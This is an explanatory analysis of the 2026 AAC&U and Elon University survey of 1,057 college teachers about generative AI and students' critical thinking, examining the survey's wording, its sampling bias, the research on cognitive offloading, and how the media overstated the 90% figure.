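# The 2026 faculty survey on AI and students' critical thinking

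## What the survey was and what its terms mean

In a survey of 1,057 American college teachers, 95% said generative AI would make students rely on it too much, and 90% said it would diminish students' critical thinking skills. The American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University released the results on 21 January 2026. Both figures reflect the teachers' predictions, and the survey did not test any students.

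The Association is a membership body for public and private colleges, mostly American. Elon, a private university in North Carolina, funds and runs the Association's partner in the survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center. *The AI Challenge*, by C. Edward Watson and Lee Rainie, reports the results. Watson is the Association's vice president for digital innovation and has written a book on teaching with AI. Rainie directs the Elon center and previously spent 24 years running internet and technology research at the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. Invitations went out on 29 October 2025, and the survey closed on 26 November. The two organizations had released a survey of college leaders in January 2025, and this time they surveyed faculty.

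The survey's organizers invited teachers they already knew of, so the respondents are a non-probability sample, meaning one not drawn at random from a known population. The design therefore provides no margin of error, and Elon University's press release, *Elon/AAC&U national survey*, warns against generalizing the results to all college teachers.

### Generative AI, offloading and overreliance

Generative AI is software that writes text, code or other content on request. Watson and Rainie named ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"; 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper summary of a feature in *Nature*, reports that Yan Lixiang, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, built an online course with AI agents. Yan found that the AI could do all the assignments, answer the questions and join the discussions, so a student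 would not need to think at all.

Psychologists have a broader term, cognitive offloading, for handing a mental task to a tool. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives calculators and satellite navigation as familiar examples. The term is neutral, since people usually offload work for good reasons. Overreliance is the harmful kind of offloading, in which students use AI to replace work they need to do themselves or accept its answers without checking them. Whether a particular use counts as overreliance depends on the purpose of the assignment. A chemistry student who has AI format a reference list has probably lost nothing, but a student who does the same in a course on citing sources misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide. Watson and Rainie did not define overreliance in their report, so the 95% may not all have had the same thing in mind.

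A student can also use the same chatbot in very different ways. Cash and colleagues give the example of a student with a math problem, who could submit the AI's answer unread, read through its solution first, or ask only for a hint about how to start. Tutoring use means asking for explanations or feedback, and delegating use means having AI produce the work. Some papers call these augmentation and automation. In *Is AI making us dumber?*, a summary of the research, Rosen (2026) sees the danger to learning mainly in AI that replaces effort and is more hopeful about tools that guide.

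### What critical thinking is

The teachers received no definition of critical thinking either. A workable one is weighing evidence and arguments to decide what to believe or do, which is close to the wording the philosopher Robert Ennis proposed in 1985. According to 张, some educators stress analysis and reasoning, others the ability to judge whether evidence is reliable, and others the habit of looking back for one's own mistakes. The Delphi Report, which presented an expert panel's conclusions in 1990, separated the skills of critical thinking, such as drawing inferences, from dispositions such as curiosity and open-mindedness. This distinction matters for AI because a student could keep the skills but lose the inclination to use them.

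A longer-running dispute is whether critical thinking is one general skill. The psychologist Diane Halpern holds that it is, and that students can learn to spot a weak argument and carry that ability from one subject to another if they practice it in varied settings. Paul Kirschner, an educational psychologist at the Open University of the Netherlands, holds that critical thinking makes sense only within a particular discipline. On this view, a good neurologist is not necessarily any good with a cardiac case. A scientist judging an experiment has to know the relevant theory and what would count as evidence for the hypothesis, while a historian judges a document by comparing it with other records. Students who can explain in class why correlation is not causation often fail to notice when somebody outside class confuses the two.

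That last observation weakens the general view but doesn't refute it, because Halpern already concedes that transfer is hard when she insists on varied practice. The main question is how much practice in one subject improves judgment in another. Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, takes a position close to Kirschner's. In an interview, 虎嗅网's *对话认知心理学家* (2026), he argues that reasoning and problem-solving draw on knowledge already in memory, and that looking things up interrupts the train of thought. If he is right, students who learn less history because of AI will think less critically about history, even if their general reasoning ability is unchanged. A general reasoning test could miss this harm entirely.

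### How AI use could weaken thinking

The most direct route is lost practice, since people learn skills by practicing them and a student who delegates an assignment skips the practice. One of the surveyed teachers wrote that "doing hard stuff is what makes you learn." By 张's account of the *Nature* feature, Willingham likewise says that learning comes from mental processing, which usually takes effort, and that AI removes the effort. AIhub's *How does AI affect how we learn?* (2025) mentions a study in which students who used ChatGPT more while learning did worse later on similar tasks without it. This is weak evidence on its own, since students who find the material hard may also use ChatGPT more.

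Practice also maintains skills people already have. Cash and colleagues describe a study of doctors who look for adenomas, a kind of growth, during colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. Every doctor got the tool, so there was no comparison group, and other changes over those months could explain part of the drop. Still, this route has the longest research record of all the routes, because psychologists have studied practice and forgetting for over a century.

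AI may also leave students with a false sense of understanding. 张 describes research from 2021 in which people who had just used Google mistook what they had found for their own knowledge and overestimated how well they could answer questions without the internet. In a 2023 follow-up, people who searched for explanations became more confident in their own ability to explain. People using a search engine still have to open pages and compare them, but a chatbot does that for them. The paper *The Effortless Trap*, as summarized in *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter on AI in higher education, calls the result "unproductive success," meaning a correct output without the struggle that builds understanding.

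Cash and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people mistake AI output for their own thinking. They describe an experiment that gives some evidence against the idea. People studied a topic with either Google or an AI tool and then advised a friend from memory. The AI users spent less time, learned less and gave less helpful advice. They also felt less ownership of what they knew, so they seem to have had some sense that it was not fully their own.

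Uncritical acceptance is a different problem because the student may learn something false. *The evidence underneath*, a survey of the research, describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, who gave nearly 1,400 people access to AI while they worked on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning "cognitive surrender". The Quantum Record's *Research Highlights Benefits of AI Literacy and Questioning Outputs* summarizes a Finnish study of 75 trainee teachers, in which the weaker performers copied and accepted AI output while the stronger ones refined their prompts and checked facts. Copying may have caused the weaker performance, or weaker students may be more likely to copy. Willingham holds that the more people know about a field, the better they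 recognize a wrong answer from AI, which suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. 张 reports that Thomas Nygren of Uppsala University therefore tells students to form a view and their reasons for it before they ask AI.

Finally, students may give up sooner, which would harm their disposition to think before it harmed their skill. Willingham says in the 虎嗅网 interview that people avoid thinking when they can, and keep at a problem only while it seems solvable and they trust themselves to solve it. It seems plausible that being able to get an instant answer makes it harder to stay stuck for an hour. Some of Yan's students disliked AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning, because this took longer, and preferred ChatGPT, which simply answered. The general press has raised this worry too. 人民网 ran an article in 2026 under the headline *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折*, meaning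 that ten minutes of AI use reduces people's concentration.

### Four claims in one headline

Within a month of the survey's release, Education Next's *AI Didn’t Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* opened with the 90% figure as a sign of a growing consensus that AI is bad for students. But "AI will diminish critical thinking" can mean at least four things, and a teacher could agree with the statement while having only one in mind.

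Suppose a first-year student has a week to write an essay on whether Prohibition failed in the United States. She asks a chatbot for a thesis and a draft, smooths the wording and hands it in.

**She thought less about this essay.** She never weighed the fall in drinking against the rise of bootlegging, because the draft already contained that comparison. When a student delegates, this is true almost by definition, and it is not obviously bad. People with calculators also think less about long division. The philosopher Schultz (2026) makes the related point in *Let's Get Critical* that AI can supply the assignment but cannot do a person's critical thinking for them. The essay may be good, but it is no longer evidence that she thought critically.

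**She learned less about Prohibition.** In an exam a month later, without a chatbot, she cannot say why the Eighteenth Amendment passed. 张 cites American teachers who already see something like this in students who hand in fluent papers but cannot explain the arguments in them. But thinking less about the essay doesn't necessarily mean she learned less, because she might have spent the free evenings reading two books about Prohibition.

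**She reasons worse in general.** In a public health course that same term, she reads that a city imposed a curfew and crime fell, and she does not ask what else changed that year. This supports the claim only if she would have been better at such questions had she written her history essay herself. Whether critical thinking is a general skill is disputed. If it is, skipping practice in history could hurt her in public health. On Kirschner's view, the harm would mostly stay in history and would spread only if she also delegated her work in other subjects.

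A loss in reasoning ability may or may not last. Two years later, a student who has stopped using AI, or has taken a job that does not allow it, might still reason worse than she otherwise would. Or she might have caught up after a few weeks of doing her own work. Cash and colleagues say it is far too early to know the long-term effects of offloading to AI.

Cash and colleagues also make a distinction that helps with the claim about general reasoning. They separate knowledge and learned skills, such as arithmetic, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory (the capacity to hold things in mind while using them). They expect people who offload a skill entirely to lose it or never acquire it. They worry less about the basic abilities, because decades of attempts to train them have mostly improved performance on the trained task and little else, and abilities that barely rise with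 practice may not fall much without it. But they acknowledge that schooling does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, so years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might lower them. Critical thinking is closer to a skill, since people learn it and need knowledge to exercise it. The student could therefore lose a good deal of it even if her working memory stayed intact.

### How researchers test such claims

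Comparing students who use AI with students who don't is a poor test of AI's effects, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The users may be busier, or less interested in the course. In a randomized experiment, the researchers decide by chance who writes the essay with AI and who writes it without. This spreads busy and uninterested students roughly evenly across both groups, and more evenly the larger the groups are. If the groups then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to AI.

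They also have to choose what to measure. An unaided test, which students take without AI, measures what they learned. A grade on an essay written with a chatbot partly reflects the chatbot's work. In a school experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, students with an AI tool that would solve math problems for them did better than their classmates on the practice questions but worse on a later test without it. Many studies do not clearly separate these two kinds of measurement. *The Wrong Test* (2026), an essay on measuring learning, examines a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of research on ChatGPT and student performance. Of the 51 studies behind the meta-analysis's performance estimate, only nine clearly barred ChatGPT during the test, nine allowed it, and 33 did not report whether it was allowed.

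Because tests use different scales, researchers usually state the size of an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores in a group. Suppose an exam has an average of 70 and an SD of 10. If the scores follow the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of students score between 60 and 80. To get the effect of AI, researchers subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the SD:

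effect = (average with AI − average without AI) / SD

If test scores had a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, and the students who had used AI averaged 68 while the others averaged 70, the effect would be (68 − 70) / 10, or −0.2 SD. A student in the middle of the AI group would then score better than about 42% of the other group, instead of the 50% expected if AI had made no difference.

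## What the 1,057 teachers were asked and how they answered

The 90% figure comes from one line of question 29, "Diminish critical thinking skills." Teachers were asked "to what extent" they believed generative AI tools "may impact students in the future" in nine "aspects of their academic lives." Four were benefits and five were harms. For each, they could choose "a lot," "some," "not much" or "not at all." Watson and Rainie published the complete answers in a separate results document. The table below follows the order of their questionnaire.

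| Possible effect on students | A lot | Some | Not much | Not at all | A lot or some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance and customize learning | 24% | 37% | 14% | 18% | 61% |
| Improve research skills | 14% | 27% | 18% | 35% | 41% |
| Increase creativity | 10% | 17% | 22% | 48% | 27% |
| Increase ability to write clearly and persuasively | 15% | 25% | 16% | 42% | 40% |
| Develop an overreliance on generative AI | 76% | 19% | 2% | 1% | 95% |
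| Diminish critical thinking skills | 66% | 24% | 6% | 2% | 90% |
| Increase concerns about academic integrity | 76% | 18% | 3% | 1% | 94% |
| Decrease attention spans | 62% | 21% | 10% | 3% | 83% |
| Widen digital inequities | 58% | 23% | 7% | 2% | 81% |

The publicized figures are the sums in the last column. For critical thinking, two-thirds of the teachers chose "a lot", and "some" answers make up only about a quarter of the 90%. "Some" is vague, and a teacher who expected a slight effect on a few students could reasonably have chosen it. Another 8% expected little or no harm. The rows add up to less than 100% because Watson and Rainie left out people who skipped an item. About 10% skipped digital inequities, more than any other item, perhaps because teachers know less about which students can afford which tools.

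The low answers are hard to interpret because each line described a change in only one direction. For a teacher who thought AI would make students write worse, the best available answer on the writing line was "not at all", so the 42% there includes both people who expected no change and people who expected harm. Teachers also had no way to answer that AI would improve critical thinking. The 90% can't be compared with an earlier figure. Watson and Rainie (2025), in *Leading Through Disruption*, asked 337 college leaders the same question a year earlier, but none of the eight lines was about critical thinking.

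Customized learning was the only benefit that a majority expected. But when asked whether they would offer self-paced, personalized instruction built on generative AI in the next five years, 56% of the teachers answered "not at all" and 32% answered "a lot" or "some."

### Forecasts that allowed for improvement

Teachers were also asked to consider "the positives and negatives" and predict how generative AI would affect student learning outcomes at their own institution over the next five years. 62% expected outcomes to get worse, 27% expected them to get better, 7% expected little change and 6% didn't know. These figures add up to slightly over 100% because of rounding. The pessimists also predicted larger changes, with 38% expecting outcomes to become a great deal worse and 8% expecting them to become a great deal better.

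Pessimists about learning outcomes still outnumbered optimists by more than two to one, but their 62% share was far below the 90% who expected a loss of critical thinking. Some teachers must have expected both that loss and better learning outcomes. If nearly everyone answered both questions, this group was at least 17% of the sample, because 90% and 27% add up to 117%. A chemistry teacher might think that patient, customized explanations will get more students through the course, but that those students will question less of what they read. Another teacher might expect a small loss in critical thinking and a larger gain elsewhere. The 62% is therefore a better estimate than the 90% of how many respondents thought AI would be bad for learning on balance.

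Fewer teachers were pessimistic about students' wider prospects, though pessimists again outnumbered optimists by more than two to one. When asked about students' overall lives at the institution, 54% expected AI's impact to be more negative than positive, 19% expected it to be more positive than negative, and 19% expected an even mix. For careers in the teacher's own field, 49% expected a mostly negative impact and 20% a mostly positive one.

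All of these answers are forecasts. The survey came closest to asking about past changes in students' academic work when it asked how generative AI had affected the quality of "your students' research." Of the teachers, 48% said the quality had become worse, including 23% who chose "a lot for the worse," while 20% said it had improved and 31% said neither. So although the teachers were generally pessimistic about the future, about half did not report a decline so far.

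Even the 48% figure doesn't directly measure critical thinking. Teachers judge research by the papers students hand in, and a paper can get worse because the chatbot invented its references, even if the student's own reasoning hasn't declined.

The survey also asked the teachers this question about their own research, and the answers were very different. Twenty-seven percent said generative AI had improved their research, 6% said it had made it worse, and 65% reported no effect. One explanation is that professors know their fields well enough to catch a chatbot's mistakes, which fits Willingham's view that knowledge helps people spot a wrong answer. Another is that people judge their own habits more kindly than other people's. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and both probably contribute.

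### Cheating, and what counts as cheating

The teachers were asked whether cheating on their campus had increased since generative AI became widely available. Fifty-seven percent said it had increased a lot, 21% said it had increased a little, 5% said it had not changed, and 18% did not know. The question had no option for a decrease, though few teachers would probably have chosen it.

A teacher's impression of a whole campus may rest partly on talk among colleagues, but a separate question asked about the teacher's own courses. There, 33% had dealt with many academic integrity cases involving generative AI and 40% with a few. Rainie stressed this direct experience when he spoke to Elon News Network (2026), the university's student news organization, and linked it to the finding that 86% thought generative AI was likely to affect the work and role of college teachers.

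Two-thirds of the teachers (66%) considered themselves very or somewhat effective at recognizing AI-generated content, but only 46% said the same of their colleagues, partly because 15% did not know how good their colleagues were. Far fewer (23%) had confidence in detection software, and 31% of the teachers used it. One respondent told Watson and Rainie that administrators would not pursue cases of suspected AI use because nobody could prove them.

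The teachers also disagreed about which uses are cheating. They were asked whether each of five ways a student might use the tool was legitimate or cheating.

| What the student does | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorms and refines project ideas with AI, then adopts them | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Has AI improve the work, for instance by checking facts, fixing citations or adjusting structure | 60% | 23% | 16% |
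| Writes a draft, asks AI what would earn an A under the grading rubric, and makes the edits | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Follows a detailed AI outline to write a paper | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| Has AI write the first draft, then edits it | 11% | 76% | 13% |

Broadly, the more of the paper AI produces, the more teachers object. This resembles the line between tutoring use and delegating use, but many teachers draw the line elsewhere. A third of the teachers called it cheating to ask for feedback on a finished draft, even though the student in that example wrote the whole paper. The example's mention of an A may have put some of them off, since it makes the student sound more interested in the grade than in the essay. Nearly a quarter objected even to help with facts and citations.

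This disagreement affects how to read the 78% who reported more cheating. Teachers are divided on whether writing from an AI outline is cheating or ordinary help, so part of the reported rise could come from a new and popular practice that about half of them disapprove of. That seems unlikely to explain most of the rise, though, because three-quarters of the teachers agreed about the AI-written first draft, and using a chatbot that way is fairly common.

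Teachers were also strict about their own use of AI. Most said it was cheating to use AI to write parts of a journal article (82%) or to grade essays (71%). When asked separately, 11% admitted to having used it for grading, mostly "a little." They were more lenient about syllabuses, and half accepted having AI write a first draft that the teacher then edits.

Most teachers (74%) expected generative AI to harm the "integrity and value" of academic degrees, including 36% who expected a lot of harm. Only 8% expected degrees to benefit. The question combined integrity with value, but a degree could certify less than it used to while employers kept paying just as much for it.

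### Teachers' own use of AI

Of the respondents, 26% never used generative AI for personal or professional purposes. Another 23% used it no more than once a week, 20% several times a week, and 31% about once a day or more. Non-users made up 40% of arts and humanities teachers, compared with 28% of social science teachers. This affects the totals because arts and humanities teachers were the largest group in the sample, at 37%.

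Thirty-two percent of the teachers chose not to use AI for teaching, some of them on principle. One wrote, "Never. AI diminishes human agency." The most common use in courses was developing or revising ordinary assignments (47%), and almost as many teachers (45%) had set assignments that required students to use AI tools and assess them. Some had used AI to generate bad essays and broken computer code for students to repair. Rainie told Elon News Network that many professors were learning what the tools are good for at the same time as their students.

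Watson and Rainie did not publish separate answers to question 29 for teachers who used AI every day and those who never used it, so the published results don't show whether daily users were less worried about critical thinking. The comparison would be useful because teachers who have never used a chatbot can still judge students' essays, but are less able to say what a student might gain from using one well.

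### AI literacy and rules

Most of the teachers (69%) covered AI literacy somewhere in their instruction. In the questionnaire, this meant teaching about AI's capabilities and limitations, ethics, and prompt engineering (phrasing requests to get better results from the tool). Fewer (49%) thought it very or extremely important for students to develop AI literacy before graduating, and 13% considered it irrelevant to their students' success.

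So some teachers were covering a subject they did not rate very highly. One possible reason is that much of this teaching consists of warnings. When asked which issues they needed to address in their own classes, 79% rated hallucinations, the false statements that AI tools produce, as very necessary, the highest share for any issue. Teaching students to doubt and check a fluent answer gives them practice in critical thinking, or at least in the part of it that involves checking evidence.

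When asked what stood in the way of adopting AI tools in their department's existing courses, 92% of the teachers named concerns about diminished learning outcomes, including 69% who considered this a big obstacle. Most (82%) named resistance from other teachers, but only 28% named resistance from students.

Most teachers (87%) had written their own guidelines or policies on how students may use generative AI. Fewer reported that their institution (48%) or department (35%) had written any, and 13% did not know whether their institution had a policy. The institution and department figures are shares of teachers, not of colleges or departments, and two colleagues at the same college could give opposite answers.

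Because teachers also disagree about which uses are legitimate, a student taking four courses may well face four different sets of rules. Her history teacher might allow an AI outline that her sociology teacher would report her for. More institutions had set up a task force on generative AI (55% of teachers reported one) than had written guidelines.

### What teachers wrote in their own words

Teachers could choose to list up to three human skills and traits that colleges would need to cultivate more as generative AI spreads. Watson and Rainie report that critical thinking was by far the dominant theme, but they give no counts, so it is unclear how far ahead it was. The teachers had rated the item about critical thinking three questions earlier, which may have put the phrase in some people's minds.

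The survey didn't define critical thinking, so these answers are the best available clue to what the teachers meant by it. They wrote about skepticism, verification, reasoning, judgment and discernment. Most of this fits a definition like Ennis's, with a strong emphasis on checking AI output. Many argued that without such skills, AI would speed up the spread of misinformation and make people intellectually passive.

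In related answers, teachers feared that AI was already undermining the older academic habits of deep reading, sustained attention, independent analysis, and writing as a way of thinking. The fear about writing helps explain why an AI first draft bothers so many of them, even when the student edits it carefully.

Other comments show the range of opinion. "Students are giving over their thinking power every time they rely on AI," one teacher wrote. Another expected AI tools to help as long as they supplement instruction rather than replace it, and wanted colleges to teach students to treat the output with discretion.

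### Discrepancies between the published documents

The survey's results appeared in a report, a results document, a set of slides and a press release, and their numbers don't always match. The results document is the safest to rely on because it lists every answer separately, so readers can redo the sums.

The share expecting "a lot" of overreliance is 76% there and 75% in the other three, which may be due to rounding. Three discrepancies are larger. For digital inequities, the results document and the report's text give 81%, but a chart in the report and another in Watson and Rainie's slides show 91%. The lower figure is right, since the separate answers are 58% and 23%. For colleges that had not prepared their non-faculty staff to use generative AI, the report gives 57% and Elon University's press release gives 67%. The lower figure is right here too, since 29% answered "not very prepared"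 and 28% "not at all prepared." The report's text also gives 55% for colleges unprepared to use AI in operations such as recruitment and fundraising, but the separate answers add up to 45%.

There are also smaller errors. One slide gives the share of teachers who say cheating has increased a lot as 58% instead of 57%. A passage in the report refers to student "productivity" where the survey asked about creativity, and the report's chart of future effects leaves out academic integrity. Watson and Rainie list engineering teachers, at 48%, among those most fearful about their students' careers, although 49% of the whole sample gave the same answer. The published breakdown of disciplines does not include engineering and adds up to only 87%.

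All four documents give the same critical thinking result, 90% in total and 66% for "a lot." Only the report's opening pages are confusing, because they use different figures. In the foreword, the Association's president writes that 90% of teachers are worried about critical thinking, while in the introduction, Elon's president writes that two-thirds believe AI will diminish it. The two-thirds figure includes only the teachers who answered "a lot."

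## What the 90% figure can and cannot show

Watson and Rainie call their own survey "non-scientific" and write that the results are "not generalizable for the entire population of college faculty members." Strictly, the 90% describes only the 1,057 people who replied, though most people who quote it want to say something about American college teachers in general. The figure can support a weaker claim about teachers in general, but how weak depends on who received the invitation, who didn't reply and how respondents understood the question.

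### The mailing lists and the people on them

According to the slides Watson and Rainie released, the names came from the Association's and Elon's mailing lists combined. The slides do not include the number of names, the split between the two lists or how people came to be on them. Presumably many had signed up for a newsletter, gone to a conference or joined an earlier project. The Association promotes liberal education, so teachers who follow its work may care more than most about critical thinking and worry more about losing it. But the Association also runs an institute on teaching with AI, whose founding director is Watson, and teachers who joined the list through the institute may be keener on AI than their colleagues. It is hard to guess which group is larger.

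Watson and Rainie published no response rate either. The 1,057 respondents could be 20% of the people invited or 1%. That count includes everyone who answered at least some of the questions, and Watson and Rainie did not publish how many finished.

Rainie has worked with a similar sample before and published more details about it. *How Teens Do Research in the Digital World* (Purcell, Rainie and colleagues, 2012) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 2,462 American schoolteachers. The researchers used a list of 42,879 teachers of Advanced Placement courses (college-level classes in high schools) and another of 5,869 teachers who had trained with the National Writing Project, a network for writing teachers. The response rates were 12% and 14%, and 2,067 teachers finished the questionnaire. The sample was not representative and the researchers computed no margin of error, but readers can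 tell from the response rates that about seven in eight of the invited teachers did not take part.

Full professors were heavily overrepresented among the 2025 respondents, based on a rough comparison with American faculty as a whole. They made up 39% of respondents, according to the published profile. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, counted 192,300 full professors among 859,825 full-time faculty in fall 2023, or 22%. Their share of all faculty is probably nearer 13%, because part-time teachers rarely hold that rank and made up 44% of the 1.5 million faculty counted in NCES's *Characteristics of Postsecondary Faculty* (2024).

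Teachers in less secure jobs are correspondingly underrepresented. Non-tenured instructors, including adjuncts and lecturers, were 26% of the respondents. In *Data Snapshot*, an analysis of federal data for the American Association of University Professors, Colby (2025) found that 68% of faculty held appointments that could not lead to tenure. The two categories don't match exactly, because some professors have no prospect of tenure, but the gap is too wide for the difference in definitions to explain.

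Arts and humanities teachers were 37% of the respondents. The federal figures for comparison date back to fall 2003, when fine arts and humanities together made up about 17% of faculty, according to NCES's *Full-time and part-time faculty and instructional staff in degree-granting postsecondary institutions*. That count leaves out history and philosophy, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. About one in eight faculty taught health subjects in 2003, but Watson and Rainie's profile has no health category.

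The mix of respondents' fields can change a survey's results. Among arts and humanities teachers, 66% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their students' careers, compared with 49% of the whole sample, so the figure for the other respondents must have been about 39%. If arts and humanities teachers had made up 17% of the sample, the overall figure would have been about 44%.

Watson and Rainie did not publish the critical thinking answers by field, but simple arithmetic limits how much the mix of fields could have raised the 90% figure. Suppose every arts and humanities teacher in the sample expected a loss of critical thinking. They would account for 37 of the 90 percentage points. The remaining 53 would come from the other 63% of respondents, 84% of whom would have expected a loss. If arts and humanities teachers made up only 17% of the sample, the total would be 87%. The same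 calculation for full professors, reduced from 39% of the sample to 13%, gives 86%. So neither imbalance alone accounts for much of the 90%.

These corrections only adjust for traits that Watson and Rainie recorded. A worried biology adjunct and an unworried one have the same recorded profile, and the bigger risk is that worried and unworried faculty were not equally likely to open the survey email.

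### If worried teachers replied more often

News reports of polls usually give a margin of error. For a random sample, the standard formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at 0.90 and n at 1,057, the margin comes to about 1.8 percentage points. If pollsters drew many random samples of that size, about 95% of them would produce a figure within 1.8 points of the true one.

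That margin does not apply to this survey, because the formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. With 10,000 replies from the same lists, the formula would give a margin of 0.6 points, but the larger sample would not reduce any tendency of worried teachers to reply more often.

The survey would overstate concern if worried teachers were more likely to reply. Suppose 11,000 teachers received the invitation, of whom 9,000 expected AI to diminish critical thinking and 2,000 did not. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second replied, the survey would collect 900 responses from the first group and 100 from the second. The published figure would be 90%, although only 82% of the invited teachers held that view.

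In general, if s is the share among respondents and worried teachers were k times as likely to reply as the rest, then

share among those invited = (s / k) / (s / k + 1 − s)

The table applies this to both critical thinking figures. In the last column, the "worried" teachers are only those who would have answered "a lot." The values of k are illustrative because nobody knows the true value.

| How likely worried teachers were to reply, compared with the rest | If 90% of respondents said "a lot" or "some" | If 66% of respondents said "a lot" |
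|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% | 80% |
| Equally likely | 90% | 66% |
| Twice as likely | 82% | 49% |
| Three times as likely | 75% | 39% |
| Nine times as likely | 50% | 18% |

The 90% figure is fairly robust to differences in who replied. If only half of the teachers invited were worried, the worried ones would have to have replied at nine times the rate of the others, say 18% against 2%. That seems very unlikely, partly because few respondents rejected AI outright. When Watson and Rainie asked how important it was for colleges to bring generative AI into classrooms and campus life, 15% said the tools were harmful and had no place there, 18% called them essential across the institution, and 53% said it depends on the context. If opponents of AI had been much more likely to reply, the 15% would probably be a good deal higher.

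The 66% depends much more than the 90% on who chose to respond. If teachers who expected "a lot" of damage were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be slightly under half. That difference is easy to believe, because people with strong feelings about a subject have more reason to fill out a questionnaire about it, and these teachers presumably had the strongest feelings. But AI enthusiasts could instead have been more eager to respond, in which case both figures are too low.

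The reasoning so far covers only the people on the mailing lists. For American faculty in general, k must also account for differences in how likely teachers were to be on a list. If worried teachers were twice as likely as others to be on a list, and twice as likely to reply, k would be four. The 90% would then correspond to 69% of all faculty, and the 66% to about a third. It therefore seems reasonable to believe that most American college teachers expected at least some loss of critical thinking, but it is uncertain whether most expected a large one.

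### What the question invited teachers to say

Even with a perfect sample, the question's wording would limit what the 90% figure shows. Watson and Rainie asked to what extent teachers believed that AI tools "may impact" students in the future. A teacher who thinks the damage is possible but unlikely could honestly answer "some."

The question also has no time limit, whereas the one about learning outcomes specified five years. It leaves open which students are meant, how they would use AI, and what level of critical thinking to compare them with. One teacher may have been thinking of next year's first-year students, and another of a generation that grew up with chatbots.

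The item also gave respondents no way to answer that AI would improve critical thinking. A balanced version would have offered a scale from "improve a lot" through "no change" to "diminish a lot." The question on learning outcomes did have such a scale, which probably explains some of the gap between its 62% and the 90%.

The 2012 survey of schoolteachers shows how much one-sided statements can matter. When asked how the internet and search tools had affected students' research habits overall, 77% of the teachers chose "mostly positive." Yet 87% agreed that digital technologies were creating "an easily distracted generation with short attention spans." At least 64% must have given both answers, which are compatible because a student can find better material and still lose focus. Anyone who saw only the 87% would have misjudged what the teachers thought overall.

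Purcell and colleagues found that 88% of teachers agreed that today's students have "fundamentally different cognitive skills" because of technology, while 47% agreed that today's students "are really no different" from earlier generations and just have different tools. At least a third of the teachers therefore agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile. Some may have had a subtle distinction in mind, but a fair number were probably agreeing with whatever sounded sensible at the time, a familiar problem with agree-or-disagree questions.

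A general tendency to agree can't explain most of the 2025 result, though. The teachers were plainly judging each item separately. The list began with four benefits, which they were willing to reject, and almost half answered "not at all" to the idea that AI might increase creativity. The order of the items may have had a smaller effect. Critical thinking came right after overreliance, which drew the most agreement, and a teacher who had just marked "a lot" there might have repeated the answer.

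The 90% figure in the press release combines the "some" and "a lot" responses, which produced the largest available number. The two-thirds figure cited by Elon's president is also accurate, but the two figures leave different impressions, so readers need both.

### How a possibility became a finding

Reports of the result used firmer wording than the questionnaire, which said "may." In Elon University's press release, 90% of the respondents said that AI "will diminish students' critical thinking skills." Fox News then began its story by saying that an overwhelming majority of college faculty were concerned that AI "is harming" those skills, which turned a possible future effect into a present one. Many readers stop at the first paragraph, so they would miss the later reference to what teachers believed AI "would" do.

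Fox News similarly reported, from another answer, that according to the survey, students' research capabilities "are also suffering." It based this on the impression of 48% of teachers that AI had made their students' research worse, not on a measurement.

Some accounts of the survey also extended its results from the respondents to faculty in general. The press release's headline attributed the fear of overreliance to "95% of college faculty," though a note directly underneath said the survey was non-scientific. Elon News Network repeated the 95% of college faculty and dropped the note. Fox News included the word "non-scientific" late in its article but didn't explain that the results don't apply to other teachers. Columbia Gorge News, a local paper, described the respondents as "sampled nationwide," which sounds like a random sample. In the trade press, The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Express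 Deep Concern Over AI's Impact on Higher Education* described faculty nationwide as "sounding alarms."

The journalists were following the press release, which refers to "faculty nationwide." On its web page for Watson and Rainie's report, the Association also promises "clear evidence" from "a national survey." The survey is national in the sense that it was not confined to one state or college, but people used to opinion polls are likely to take the word to mean that the sample represents the nation.

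Some outlets stayed closer to the original. The College Fix, a student-written news site, reported that 90% "believe" AI use will diminish critical thinking, which presents the result as an opinion about the future. Its headline, however, applied the 95% figure to both overreliance and critical thinking. The Chronicle of Higher Education presented the 90% figure as what teachers "say," but in a graphic headed "Seeing Harm to Students," which suggests that they had already observed the harm.

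Watson's comment in the press release was more careful than most of the coverage because he kept the "may," warning that generative AI "may weaken critical thinking." He slightly overstated the number, attributing the warning to "more than nine in ten" faculty when the figure for critical thinking was exactly 90%.

### What teachers are in a position to know

A forecast from people who know the subject well can be useful even if they weren't randomly sampled. College teachers read student work every week. Most respondents (88%) usually taught classes of 40 students or fewer, small enough for a teacher to notice when a student can't explain her own paper. The large share of full professors makes the sample less representative of all faculty, but it helps here because many of them were teaching long before ChatGPT appeared and can compare today's students with earlier ones.

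However, faculty increasingly read work that students produced with AI. Three-quarters of the respondents guessed that at least 60% of undergraduates at their institution used generative AI for coursework, and essays written with AI are poor evidence of what students can do alone. Some teachers also see unaided work, such as in-class exams, but Watson and Rainie did not ask whether that work had changed.

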